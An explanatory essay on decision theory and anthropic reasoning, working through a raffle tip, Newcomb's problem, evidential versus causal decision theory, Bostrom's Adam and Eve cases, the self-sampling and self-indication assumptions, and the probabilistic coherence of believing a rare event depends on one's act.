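# Acting on evidence for an improbable event that happens only if you act a certain way

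## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. One of its stranger problems concerns evidence that an improbable event will happen only if you make a certain choice, although the choice does not seem able to cause the event. Suppose you hold one of the ten thousand tickets in a fair raffle with a single prize of $50,000, to be drawn this evening in another town. A friend with an excellent forecasting record tells you that your ticket will win if and only if you walk home by the river instead of the road. The river path takes an extra hour, which you value at $20, and you can think of no way your walk could affect the draw.

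The case raises two separate questions. The first is whether you can coherently believe your friend, given everything else you believe about raffles and about yourself. The second is whether the belief, if you can coherently hold it, is a reason to walk by the river. Someone may grant that the belief is coherent and still see no reason to walk, since walking does not make the ticket win. Someone else may think that the belief would be an excellent reason to walk, but that nobody could ever be entitled to it.

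### Terms

A is the act under consideration, here walking by the river, and E is the improbable event, here your ticket winning.

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. A chance is an objective probability, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If the raffle is fair, the chance of E is one in ten thousand, and your credence should normally match it. The philosopher David Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle, but he allowed an exception, which Price (2011) explains in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. The rule does not apply to someone with "inadmissible" evidence, meaning the kind of direct access to the outcome of a chance process that people attribute to seers and crystal balls. Your friend's tip is either evidence of that kind or a sign that the raffle is not fair.

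The conditional probability P(E given A) is your credence in E on the supposition that you in fact perform A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard definition, P(E and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the hypothesis's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds. Before the tip, your odds of winning if you walk by the river are 1 to 9,999. If your friend would offer the tip 99 percent of the time when a river walk would be accompanied by a win, and 1 percent of the time when it would not, the ratio is 99. The odds then rise to 99 to 9,999, so your credence in winning, given the walk, is just under 1 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take a ratio of about 90,000. A friend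 may well be that reliable about what she ate for breakfast, but she is much less likely to be that reliable about a raffle that nobody has drawn yet. We will still assume for now that she is, so that P(E given A) is 0.9, and that P(E given not-A) is practically zero.

### Four ways for the event to depend on the act

The simplest possibility is that A causes E. Perhaps the organiser lives by the river and will fix the draw in your favour if she sees you pass. No school of decision theory would dispute that this gives you an ordinary reason to walk. Causation matters in the harder cases too, because philosophers disagree about what counts as causation. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that in some apparent puzzles of this sort an agent might properly judge that the act causes the event. The two sides of the usual dispute would then recommend the same choice.

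A and E may also go together because something earlier causes both. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. The standard example in decision theory is an imagined gene that makes people both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A predictor links A and E in the same way. If somebody studied your brain last night, predicted your route and rigged the draw to match, then the state of your brain last night caused both your walk and your win.

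The way evidence is selected can create a correlation between two events even when neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Imagine a truthful stranger who knows how the raffle will come out and which way each ticket-holder will walk. He writes to a ticket-holder, "You will win if and only if you go by the river", but only when that sentence is true. So he writes only if the person will take the river path and win, or take the road and lose. Anyone who gets the letter can be certain that taking the river path goes with winning. Yet if all ten thousand ticket-holders take the river path, whether or not they get a letter, exactly one of them gets one. If they all take the road, 9,999 do. The stranger creates the correlation by not writing to anyone who takes the river path and loses.

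The remaining possibility involves reasoning about which observer you are. The self-sampling assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set from which you regard yourself as drawn. This reasoning can change credences greatly. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes someone who gives 5 percent credence to the hypothesis that 200 billion humans will ever live and 95 percent to a total of 200 trillion. Being roughly the 60 billionth human is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so the credence in that total rises from 5 to 98 percent. If an agent can then make the future number of people depend on an unrelated rare event, the assumption makes the agent's resolution evidence about whether the event will happen. For example, Bostrom's Adam expects a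 wounded deer to limp past his cave because he has resolved to father an enormous human race unless one does. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* compares this case to the barometer too, because Adam's resolution indicates the deer without causing it.

### Two rules for choosing

P(E given A) can be the same, say 0.9, in all four situations. The two best-known decision theories disagree mainly about whether the differences between the situations should matter to your choice.

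Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news. Its formula weights the value v of each possible outcome O by the probability of that outcome conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ given A) × v(Oⱼ)

This comes to 0.9 × $50,000 − $20, or $44,980, for the river and practically nothing for the road. So an agent who follows EDT walks by the river.

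The probabilities in such a formula have to vary with the act. A student who ignores the fact that studying makes passing an exam more likely may reason that she will either pass or fail, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she had therefore better not study. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. The conditional probabilities give an expected value of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

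Conditional probabilities also register ties that no act could exploit. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss, although the one toss has no influence on the other. Take the smoking gene again, with the chapter's figures: smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstinence. V is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. The agent gives up a pleasure that she is sure does her no harm, and her prospects of cancer stay exactly where her genes have put them. (Defenders of EDT reply that someone who already feels the desire to smoke has all the evidence about her genes that smoking could give her, so that for her the two probabilities are equal.)

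Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In Lewis's version the agent considers a set of dependency hypotheses, K₁, K₂ and so on, each of which is a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. The formula is:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × v(A and Kᵢ)

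Each weight is the unconditional credence P(Kᵢ) rather than P(Kᵢ given A). Lewis insisted on this because any difference between the two reflects only what the act would tell the agent about things she cannot affect. Suppose your credence that the ticket will win, whichever way you walk, is p. Then U is $50,000p − $20 for the river and $50,000p for the road, so the road is $20 better for any p. Since the ticket hasn't been drawn yet, a causal decision theorist may prefer hypotheses about the chance of a win to hypotheses about the win itself. If she also calculates with that chance, which is one in ten thousand on either route, the ticket is worth $5 both ways and the road is still $20 better.

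The contrast can also be drawn between two kinds of supposition. Suppose first that Germany in fact had nuclear weapons in 1944. Since you know it never used them, you infer that something prevented their use, perhaps sabotage. Suppose instead that Germany had acquired them, and ask what would have happened. Hitler would probably have used them. The textbook chapter, which gives this example, matches the first kind of supposition with EDT and the second with CDT. A claim about what would have happened had something been otherwise is a counterfactual. You can be confident that you will win if you walk by the river, but still doubt, after taking the road, that you would have won if you had walked by the river.

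CDT has several formulations besides Lewis's. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that the agent should use the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his idea in print. Brian Skyrms separated the factors that the agent can influence from those she cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold. Stalnaker's assumptions may not hold for a raffle that is never drawn, because there may be no fact about how a chance process would have come out.

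### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of the two theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted that you would take both. He is right 99 percent of the time, and you know all this.

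| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The EDT formula gives:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher V whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate, so the argument does not need 99 percent accuracy.

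Let p be your credence that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the same p applies to both options because your choice cannot change what the predictor has already done. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and would be even if you could see into the opaque box, so a follower of CDT takes both.

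Philosophers have not settled the question. Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

### What the rarity of the event adds

The raffle has the payoff structure of Newcomb's problem. One option gives a small sure gain, and the other goes with a large prize without seeming to produce it. The two cases differ in that a winning ticket is improbable by any ordinary standard, while a full box need not be. If half of all players take one box, a good predictor fills about half the boxes, and a newcomer can check the record and find many one-boxers who got a million and many two-boxers who got a thousand.

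That makes the evidence much harder to come by. Your friend can hardly have a record of successes with raffles like yours, since twenty of them would mean twenty wins at ten thousand to one, and you would have suspected a crooked draw long before the twentieth. You have to trust this tip because she has been reliable on other subjects. You also have to weigh every ordinary explanation of the tip, such as that she is joking or has misunderstood something, against a hypothesis that started at one in ten thousand. Bostrom asks whether Adam, who might learn his situation from a divine message, could be sure enough that the message is authentic and that he is not dreaming. The same suspicion is central to Pascal's mugging, where the stakes are far larger because a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment.

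If E nearly always accompanies A, you cannot consistently think A much more probable than E, so E's rarity also limits how likely you can think you are to do A. A player in Newcomb's problem does not face this limit, because she can be undecided between taking one box and two while giving even odds to the box being full.

The evidence can also conflict with known chances. Newcomb's predictor presumably works by studying people, so its success is no more mysterious than any other good forecast. Price's variant removes that mechanism. A fair coin, tossed at midnight after you have chosen, determines whether the opaque box will hold the million, and a truthful informant with a crystal ball reports that the coin favours one-boxers 99 percent of the time. Lewis had noticed cases in which an agent seems to have foreknowledge of chance events, but he set them aside as "much more problematic for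 decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and said he had no firm views about them. Price objects that this amounts to withdrawing from the debate, since Lewis's own account of inadmissible evidence implies that the agent's credence should follow the crystal ball.

In Price's variant, the favoured outcome has a chance of one half, and the informant raises your credence in it to 0.99, not quite double the chance. Your friend asks you to hold a credence in winning, if you take the walk, that is nine thousand times the known chance. You could avoid this conflict between your credence and the known chance by concluding that somebody has rigged the draw. But then the chance of a win is no longer one in ten thousand, and you need to know whether the person who rigged it is responding to your walk or to a prediction of it.

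## How counting observers can tie a rare event to a choice

In the cases that Bostrom published in 2001, the agent links a rare event to his own choice by reasoning from his knowledge that he lives very early in the history of all observers. Doubts about the raffle tip are mostly about the friend who gave it, but these cases involve no friend and no rigging.

### Reasoning as if you were a random sample

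The self-sampling assumption (SSA) supplies one kind of probability, namely the probability that you would find yourself in your position if the world were a certain way. Suppose your reference class will contain N observers in total, and number them in order of birth. SSA then gives

P(you are number r, given N observers) = 1/N

for every r from 1 to N. You don't have to believe that some lottery really assigned people to their births, since SSA is only a rule for setting conditional credences. If your number is low enough to fit both a small total S and a large total L, the likelihood ratio in favour of the small total is therefore L/S. Every one of Bostrom's cases depends on making it enormous.

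Two thought experiments make SSA look reasonable. In the Dungeon, the world consists of a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of his cell should apparently be 90 percent confident that it is blue. In the Incubator, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine also creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100. You then learn that you are in cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/100 chance of being there if it landed heads, so your credence in tails should rise from 1/2 to 100/101.

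The controversial step in the Incubator is to keep treating yourself as a random sample after you learn which cell you are in. Someone who stopped doing so at that point would still get the right answer in the Dungeon. They would also avoid the strange answers below, because Adam knows he is one of the first two people.

Bostrom also argues that cosmology needs something like SSA. If the universe is big enough, somebody somewhere makes every possible observation, including misleading ones. So even a theory with the wrong gravitational constant implies that somebody will get the readings we got. To count our readings against the theory, a cosmologist has to add that such observers would be rare and that we should not expect to be among them. This reasoning applies SSA, so anyone who rejects SSA because of Adam's deer needs another principle for counting observations against such theories.

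### Adam, Eve and a billion to one

Adam and Eve are the first two humans and the only observers so far. They know for certain that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise nobody else will ever live. The reference class is all observers. If the larger population would total two billion, their probability of being among the first two is 1 if they stay childless and one in a billion if they have a child. The likelihood ratio is a billion to one in favour of childlessness.

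In Serpent's Advice, the couple want to sleep together but fear the consequences, and the serpent tells them not to worry. On ordinary biological grounds, the probability of pregnancy is about one half, or even odds. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives a risk of about one in a billion. Even if Eve has excellent statistics on human fertility (Bostrom imagines that they come from human bodies too damaged to count as observers), SSA still implies that she should ignore the risk.

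In the Lazy Adam example, Adam is tired of hunting and uses this idea to try to get dinner. He and Eve, who have a foolproof method of conceiving, form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave this morning. Let A be their forming this intention and E be the deer's arrival, which ordinarily has a probability of one in 10,000.

- odds of E before Adam considers his place in history: 1 to 9,999
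- odds of E after he multiplies by a billion: 1,000,000,000 to 9,999, or about 100,000 to 1

So P(E given A) is about 0.99999. If Adam makes no such plan and intends to stay childless whatever happens, the population is two with or without a deer, so his place in history is no evidence about whether one will come. P(E given not-A) therefore remains 0.0001. He should be almost certain that the deer will come if and only if he makes the plan.

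This works only if the couple would keep to the plan whether or not a deer appears. If they would probably have children later anyway, a large population follows in both cases, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

Eve's Card Trick applies the same method to something that has already happened. Adam shuffles a pack of cards in the morning. Later Eve, who has not touched the pack, decides that she wants the top card to have been the queen of spades, and the couple resolve to have a child unless it is. The odds that it is the queen go from 51 to 1 against to about 20 million to 1 in favour. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant in which Adam and Eve know pi only to two decimal places, and resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is 7. If they begin by giving each digit a probability of one tenth, they should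 end up more than 99.999999 percent confident that it is 7. The fifth decimal is 9 and could not have been 7 by luck, whereas a wounded deer could have happened to walk by.

By this arithmetic, Adam should also doubt that he will make the plan at all. Suppose that, before considering his place in history, he thinks he is equally likely to make the plan or to stay childless whether or not a deer comes. If he stays childless, his early birth is certain. If he makes the plan, the population stays small only if the deer comes, which has a probability of one in 10,000. Taking his early birth into account lowers his credence that he will make the plan from one half to about 0.0001. Bostrom concludes more generally that anyone who accepts SSA should think such a set-up about as unlikely as the coincidence it would produce.

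The astronomer Milan Ćirković has suggested that this makes the cases much less troubling. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that the supposed solution is itself very strange, because it makes your expectation of what you will do depend on how many descendants you would have if you did it.

### What it costs to repeat the trick

If Adam intends to use the method on several mornings, he needs a deer on each one, and he has to threaten a much larger population. The totals below assume that the mornings are independent and that the chance of a deer is one in 10,000 each time.

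| Mornings | Ordinary probability of a deer every time | Total population needed for even odds | Total population needed for a credence of 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

Bostrom gives smaller figures, and one of them seems to be a slip. He says Adam would have to intend about 10⁴⁰ offspring for ten mornings, which is within a factor of two of the table's figure. For two mornings he says "at least on the order of ten million". But ten million people would give a likelihood ratio of only five million, against ordinary odds of one to a hundred million, so Adam's credence in two deer would be about 5 percent. He would need two hundred million people to raise it to 50 percent.

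Adam's plan for tomorrow affects his credence in a deer today, because today's deer keeps the population at two only if tomorrow's deer comes as well. Suppose he threatens a population of two billion and plans for two mornings. His credence that both deer will come is about 0.91, and if the first comes, his credence in the second rises to 0.99999. With the same threat and a plan for ten mornings, ten deer in a row remain so improbable that he should expect the plan to fail at some point. His credence in a deer on the first morning is then back to about one in 10,000. He can be confident of a long run of deer only by threatening a population too large to fit on any planet.

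### UN++ and Quantum Joe

Nobody alive today can be Adam, but Bostrom thinks people might one day be in a position much like his. In his example, an all-powerful and perfectly stable world government called UN++ learns in 2100 of a series of n possible gamma ray bursts nearby. Each has a 90 percent chance of happening and would damage human settlements without destroying them. UN++ resolves to build, for every burst that happens, enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by m.

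For a single burst, the odds against it start at 1 to 9. SSA multiplies them by m, so the credence that the burst will not happen is m/(m + 9), which is the same as 1/(1 + 9/m). The bursts are independent and their effects on the population multiply, so the credence that none of them will happen is

(1/(1 + 9/m))ⁿ

With ten bursts and m = 1,000, this comes to about 0.91, whereas the ordinary probability that none of the ten will happen is 10⁻¹⁰. To get this result, UN++ has to be ready to multiply the human population by 10³⁰ (by 1,000 for each burst) if every burst occurs. A single promise to multiply it by 10¹¹ if any burst occurs would give about the same confidence with a much smaller increase. Bostrom doubts that such a plan is feasible for a long list of events. He also notes that whether UN++ has caused the bursts not to happen depends on one's theory of causation, and that this affects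 what a causal decision theorist should advise.

Quantum Joe, the last case, ties the act to an event whose chance the agent knows exactly. Joe is the only observer in the cosmos so far. He connects a quantum device, which outputs each digit from 0 to 9 with a chance of one tenth, to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the output is 0. A 0 destroys the machine, and Joe has no other way to reproduce, so there will be either one observer or 10,001 in total. The odds of a 0 therefore rise from 1:9 to 10,001:9, and Joe's credence in a 0 should be about 0.999.

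Bostrom has to exclude the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics here, because on that interpretation both outcomes occur and the clones exist regardless. He treats Joe's place in history as inadmissible evidence, which allows Joe's credence to differ from the known chance. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, instead formulates the Principal Principle so that it blocks doomsday reasoning.

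### Is a place in history evidence at all?

All these cases copy the doomsday argument, but some reasons for dismissing that argument don't apply to them. Schwarz points out in *Reasoning about doom* that the usual version considers only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, say 100 billion and 100 trillion. If every total up to some vast limit starts out equally likely, then after we account for our birth rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is only about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion. The human population has also been growing, which is some reason to expect more people.

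Neither point helps with Adam, because his world allows only two populations. Schwarz suggests testing the reasoning on similarly simple cases. One such case is a device that will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee our survival for millions of years if it is odd. SSA implies that we should be almost certain the digit is even.

Bostrom does not deny that these results are counterintuitive, but he tries to make them less troubling by separating what Adam should expect from what would have happened. An intelligent outsider who knows every objective fact that Adam knows, but is not in his reference class, should put the probability of the deer appearing at one in 10,000. Adam's extra evidence is "indexical", meaning that it concerns which person he is. We also know that many people came after Adam, so we can infer that the trick would have failed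 if he had tried it. Bostrom concludes that SSA gives Adam a reasonable but mistaken expectation and no power over deer. He thinks this is no more troubling than prisoners in red cells reasonably betting on blue.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the objection is that Adam's credence is unreasonable, whether or not he turns out to be wrong. If a theory of probability implied that people who feel lucky should be 90 percent confident of heads, we would likewise reject it without waiting to see how the coins landed.

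The paper also gives a more extreme case, in which the future will contain more than Graham's number of people unless the next hundred hands in a certain poker game are all royal flushes. With ordinary five-card hands, the probability of that run is about 10⁻⁵⁸¹. Graham's number is so much larger than 10⁵⁸¹ that SSA still implies we should be nearly certain of the royal flushes. In a less extreme example, a machine will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 is 47. If the future would otherwise contain a huge number of people, SSA implies that we should expect the number to be 47.

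The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presses a similar objection with a case called Save the Puppy. You wake up in a world that contains nobody else, only a puppy, a boulder rolling towards it, and a button that creates a trillion people. You cannot reach the puppy, so you firmly commit yourself to pressing the button unless the boulder swerves. If the boulder had one chance in a million of swerving, SSA now makes the odds about a million to one that it will. (This leaves the puppy out of the reference class.)

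Carlsmith objects that SSA implies a kind of telekinesis, and that someone who believed it would pay good money for such a button. He has no general objection to acting on correlations that are not causal. He would press the button if a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy if and only if it foresaw that he would press. But he doesn't believe that a threat to create more people could be connected in any such way with what a boulder does. Bostrom denies that anybody has paranormal powers, but this doesn't really answer the objection, since he agrees that you should expect the boulder to swerve.

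John Leslie, one of the main defenders of the doomsday argument, thinks that Eve should not accept the serpent's advice. He thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is as good as determined, and he believes the world is indeterministic. Bostrom replies that determinism has no bearing on whether SSA applies, and that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic. This second reply seems right about Eve's card, which was on top of the pack before she made her plan, and about the fifth decimal of pi. It doesn't help with Quantum Joe, because Bostrom himself stipulates a real chance process in that case, so he and Leslie still disagree about it.

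*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) gives a possible explanation of Leslie's view. An experimenter with a large pool of volunteers puts ten of them in rooms 1 to 10. The volunteer in room 10 tosses a coin and calls it. If he calls it wrong, the experimenter fills rooms 11 to 1,000 as well. If she picks everyone at random from the pool, finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms is no evidence about the toss, because she fills those rooms either way.

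Your room number is evidence in the way that SSA requires only if she guarantees you a place and, if the call is going to be wrong, gives you an equal chance of each of the thousand rooms. But she must decide whether to put you in one of the first ten before the volunteer tosses the coin, so she can do this only if she already knows the result. If she does, a low room number favours a correct call by 100 to 1. It does so because she knows the result, however, and the volunteer has no special influence on the coin. Olum doubts that our own position is much like this.

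Adlam (2024) raises a more radical doubt in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, and that in practice these credences only encode the agent's goals. If so, someone who dismisses Adam's calculation is not making a mistake.

The reference class is a related weak point. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* calls the doomsday argument absurd mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of class. Adam's case shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that K other observers exist whatever happens, perhaps on other planets, or perhaps because we decide that animals count. The likelihood ratio is then no longer a billion but

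(2,000,000,000 + K)/(2 + K)

With a million extra observers, Adam's credence in the deer falls from 0.99999 to about 0.17. With two billion, it falls to about 0.0002, only twice the ordinary probability. Even if Adam knew everything about deer and his own plans, he would still have to find out whether a distant planet is inhabited, or whether a sparrow is an observer, before deciding whether to expect the deer. In a similar example from Olum, a coin toss decides whether 990 chimpanzees will exist alongside ten humans. Even though you know you are human, under SSA your credence about the coin depends on whether chimpanzees are clever enough to belong to your reference class.

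### Counting possible observers too

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the effect completely. It is the rule that you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in direct proportion to their number. As Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, recount, Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the doomsday argument, and Tomas Kopf and colleagues then showed that the cancellation is exact. Olum sets out the calculation in general form, and it is easy to apply to Lazy Adam:

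| | Deer comes (2 people ever) | No deer (2 billion people ever) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary odds | 1 | 9,999 |
| Multiply by the number of observers | × 2 | × 2,000,000,000 |
| Multiply by the probability of being among the first two | × 1 | × 1/1,000,000,000 |
| Result | 2 | 19,998 |

The result is 1 to 9,999, the odds Adam started with. The same cancellation happens whatever the numbers are, so it returns Joe's credence to one tenth and the probability of each gamma ray burst to 90 percent.

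Olum offers several other arguments for SIA, without which this solution would be ad hoc. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to draw ten people or a thousand at random from a large pool, and puts each person drawn in a numbered room. If you are drawn, you should be 99 percent confident that she drew a thousand, because you were a hundred times more likely to be selected in that case. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, your confidence should return to 50 percent. SSA's answer would be right only if you were guaranteed a place however the coin fell. At most nine other people could have that guarantee, since the smaller draw includes only ten. Olum thinks that being born is like the random draw, and that a defender of SSA has to suppose that the world was somehow bound to contain you.

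He also notices a strange jump in SSA. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. With SSA alone, your credence in heads is one half whether the smaller number is a million or one, but it drops to zero if the number is zero. With SIA, your credence falls smoothly to zero as the number shrinks.

Some links between observers and rare events remain under SIA. Carlsmith describes a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if and only if the boulder swerves. You set up the machine and then enter a white room yourself. Far more people are now in your exact situation if the boulder has swerved, so SIA implies that you should believe it has. Before you enter, only one person is in your situation either way, and you should expect the puppy to die. If you accept SIA, you can therefore foresee that you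 will soon be confident of something you now think almost impossible. Carlsmith admits this is uncomfortable but considers it better than SSA's result, because you have no reason beforehand to pay for the machine.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA also has a well-known problem. In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the theory with a trillion times as many observers is a trillion times more likely to be true.

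Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories have equal prior probabilities, but he suggests that perhaps they shouldn't. If a stranger offers to give you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you might refuse because you think the chance of his paying is less than 10 percent. You would still refuse if he offered ten million, so you must think the chance of his paying that much is less than one in ten million. Olum says the prior probability of a theory might likewise shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

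Bostrom and Ćirković find no support in scientific practice for Olum's penalty on size. Cosmologists prefer simple theories, but they show no reluctance to believe in very large universes. Bostrom and Ćirković also vary the case so that both theories imply a universe of the same size, but one makes observers a trillion times denser, so a penalty on size cannot help. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the denser universe and loses. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, which is much greater than one in a trillion, he confidently accepts the same bet again. A penalty on the number of observers would protect him, but it would also cancel SIA, so Adam would again expect his deer.

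Carlsmith objects that SSA makes philosophers just as presumptuous in other cases. If the Earth is at the exact centre of both universes and all the extra observers know that they live elsewhere, none of them could be you, so SIA no longer favours either theory. SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, because people at the centre are a larger share of its observers. He also thinks that overruling the known chance of a coin not yet tossed is worse than holding a strong opinion about an unsettled question in cosmology. That comparison seems fair, but it doesn't make the philosopher in the physicists' case seem sensible.

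### A narrower reference class

Bostrom accepts neither SIA nor the strange advice to Adam, and he avoids both by no longer using the class of all observers. He divides each person's life into observer-moments, and you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from the moments in its reference class. Ćirković also sets out this version of the rule in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*. The class may differ from one moment to another, depending partly on what you know. If Adam's class contains only moments at which people know that they are among the first two humans, none of his descendants' moments are in it. His evidence then has a probability of 1 whether or not the deer comes, and he should expect to go hunting.

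In the 2001 paper, Bostrom left open whether a narrower reference class could do this while preserving the legitimate uses of SSA. He later came to think it could, but Carlsmith argues that it can't. In his test case, God tosses a fair coin and creates a million people either way. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. If you see that yours is red, you should surely be very confident of heads, and cosmologists need this kind of inference to reject theories on which hardly anyone would see what we see. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, a red jacket is certain on either outcome, and your credence in heads stays at one half.

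Bostrom insists on a wider reference class for cases like this. He then has to explain why Adam's class may leave out everyone who knows that they came later, when yours must include the people in blue. Bostrom and Ćirković say that the doomsday argument rests on assumptions about self-locating credence that we are free to reject, and arguably should, because their consequences are so counterintuitive. On that view, we start from the judgement that Adam should expect no deer and choose the reference class to fit it.

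## Whether such beliefs are coherent

Someone who rejects the self-sampling assumption has no reason to expect Adam's deer, but she could still get other evidence linking a rare event to an act, such as the tip about the raffle. Whatever the evidence, her credences in the act, the event and the link between them must together obey the rules of probability, which exclude some combinations that look harmless.

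### How likely the act can be

E can happen with A or without it, so P(E) is at least as large as P(E and A). By the definition of conditional probability, P(E and A) is P(A) × P(E given A). It follows that

P(A) ≤ P(E) / P(E given A)

Suppose an agent's credence in E is one in a billion and her credence in E given A is 0.99. Then her credence that she will do A can't exceed about one in a billion. If she instead thinks she is as likely to do A as not, her credence in E must be at least 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. E is then no longer improbable for her, although its chance may still be one in a billion. With the raffle's figures of 1/10,000 and 0.9, your credence that you will take the river path can't exceed one in 9,000.

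You can't coherently believe all three of the following claims: that a win is very unlikely, that it is very likely if you take the walk, and that you may well take the walk. You can coherently believe any two of them, and the rules of probability don't determine which one to give up.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an everyday example of the same constraint. He is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that he will go to Iraq must then equal his credence that she will worry, and a looser correlation would still restrict it. Presumably he would estimate how likely she is to worry from how likely he is to go. With the raffle it is more natural to reason in the other direction, because you know the odds of winning much better than you know what you will do.

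### What follows from "if and only if"

Suppose that, before the tip, you regard A and E as independent and give them credences a and e. The sentence "E if and only if A" leaves two possibilities: both are true, which had probability ae, or neither is, which had probability (1 − a)(1 − e). If you become certain of the sentence and learn nothing else, your new credence in A is

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

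and your new credence in E is the same. When a is one half, this is simply e. A ticket-holder who was undecided about her route, and who becomes certain that she will win if and only if she takes the river path, should therefore give the river path a credence of 1/10,000. She should expect to take the road and lose.

In terms of odds, the new odds of A are the old odds of A multiplied by the old odds of E. An agent can thus be confident of the rare event only if she was already even more confident of the act:

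| Credence in the river path before | Credence in the river path, and in winning, after |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 |

The figure in the left-hand column has to include the effect of the tip itself, so it is close to 1 for someone who knows that she always acts on tips like this.

Being fairly sure of the sentence also means much less than it seems to. Before the tip, the sentence has a probability of ae + (1 − a)(1 − e), which is exactly one half for an undecided agent, however rare E is. Suppose the tip is 99 times more probable if the sentence is true than if it is false. An undecided ticket-holder should then be 99 percent confident of the sentence. But almost all of that 99 percent is the probability that she takes the road and loses. The tip has raised her P(E given A) only from 1/10,000 to just under 1 percent. She can thus be 99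 percent confident that she will win if and only if she walks by the river, and also 99 percent confident that she will lose if she walks by the river.

Someone who is practically certain to walk by the river must start with a much lower credence in the sentence. For her, it amounts to predicting that her ticket will win, so her credence starts at about 1/10,000 and the same tip raises it to about 1 percent. The tip is easy to believe if you will probably take the road, but then it is of little use to you. EDT recommends the walk only if P(E given A) is high, and an undecided agent's confidence in the "if and only if" does not establish that it is.

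### What Adam should expect of himself

Adam's plan shows that coherence alone does not determine whether to revise the probability of the act or of the event. With the earlier figures, if Adam would stay childless without the plan, taking his place in history into account lowers his credence that he will make it from one half to about 0.0001.

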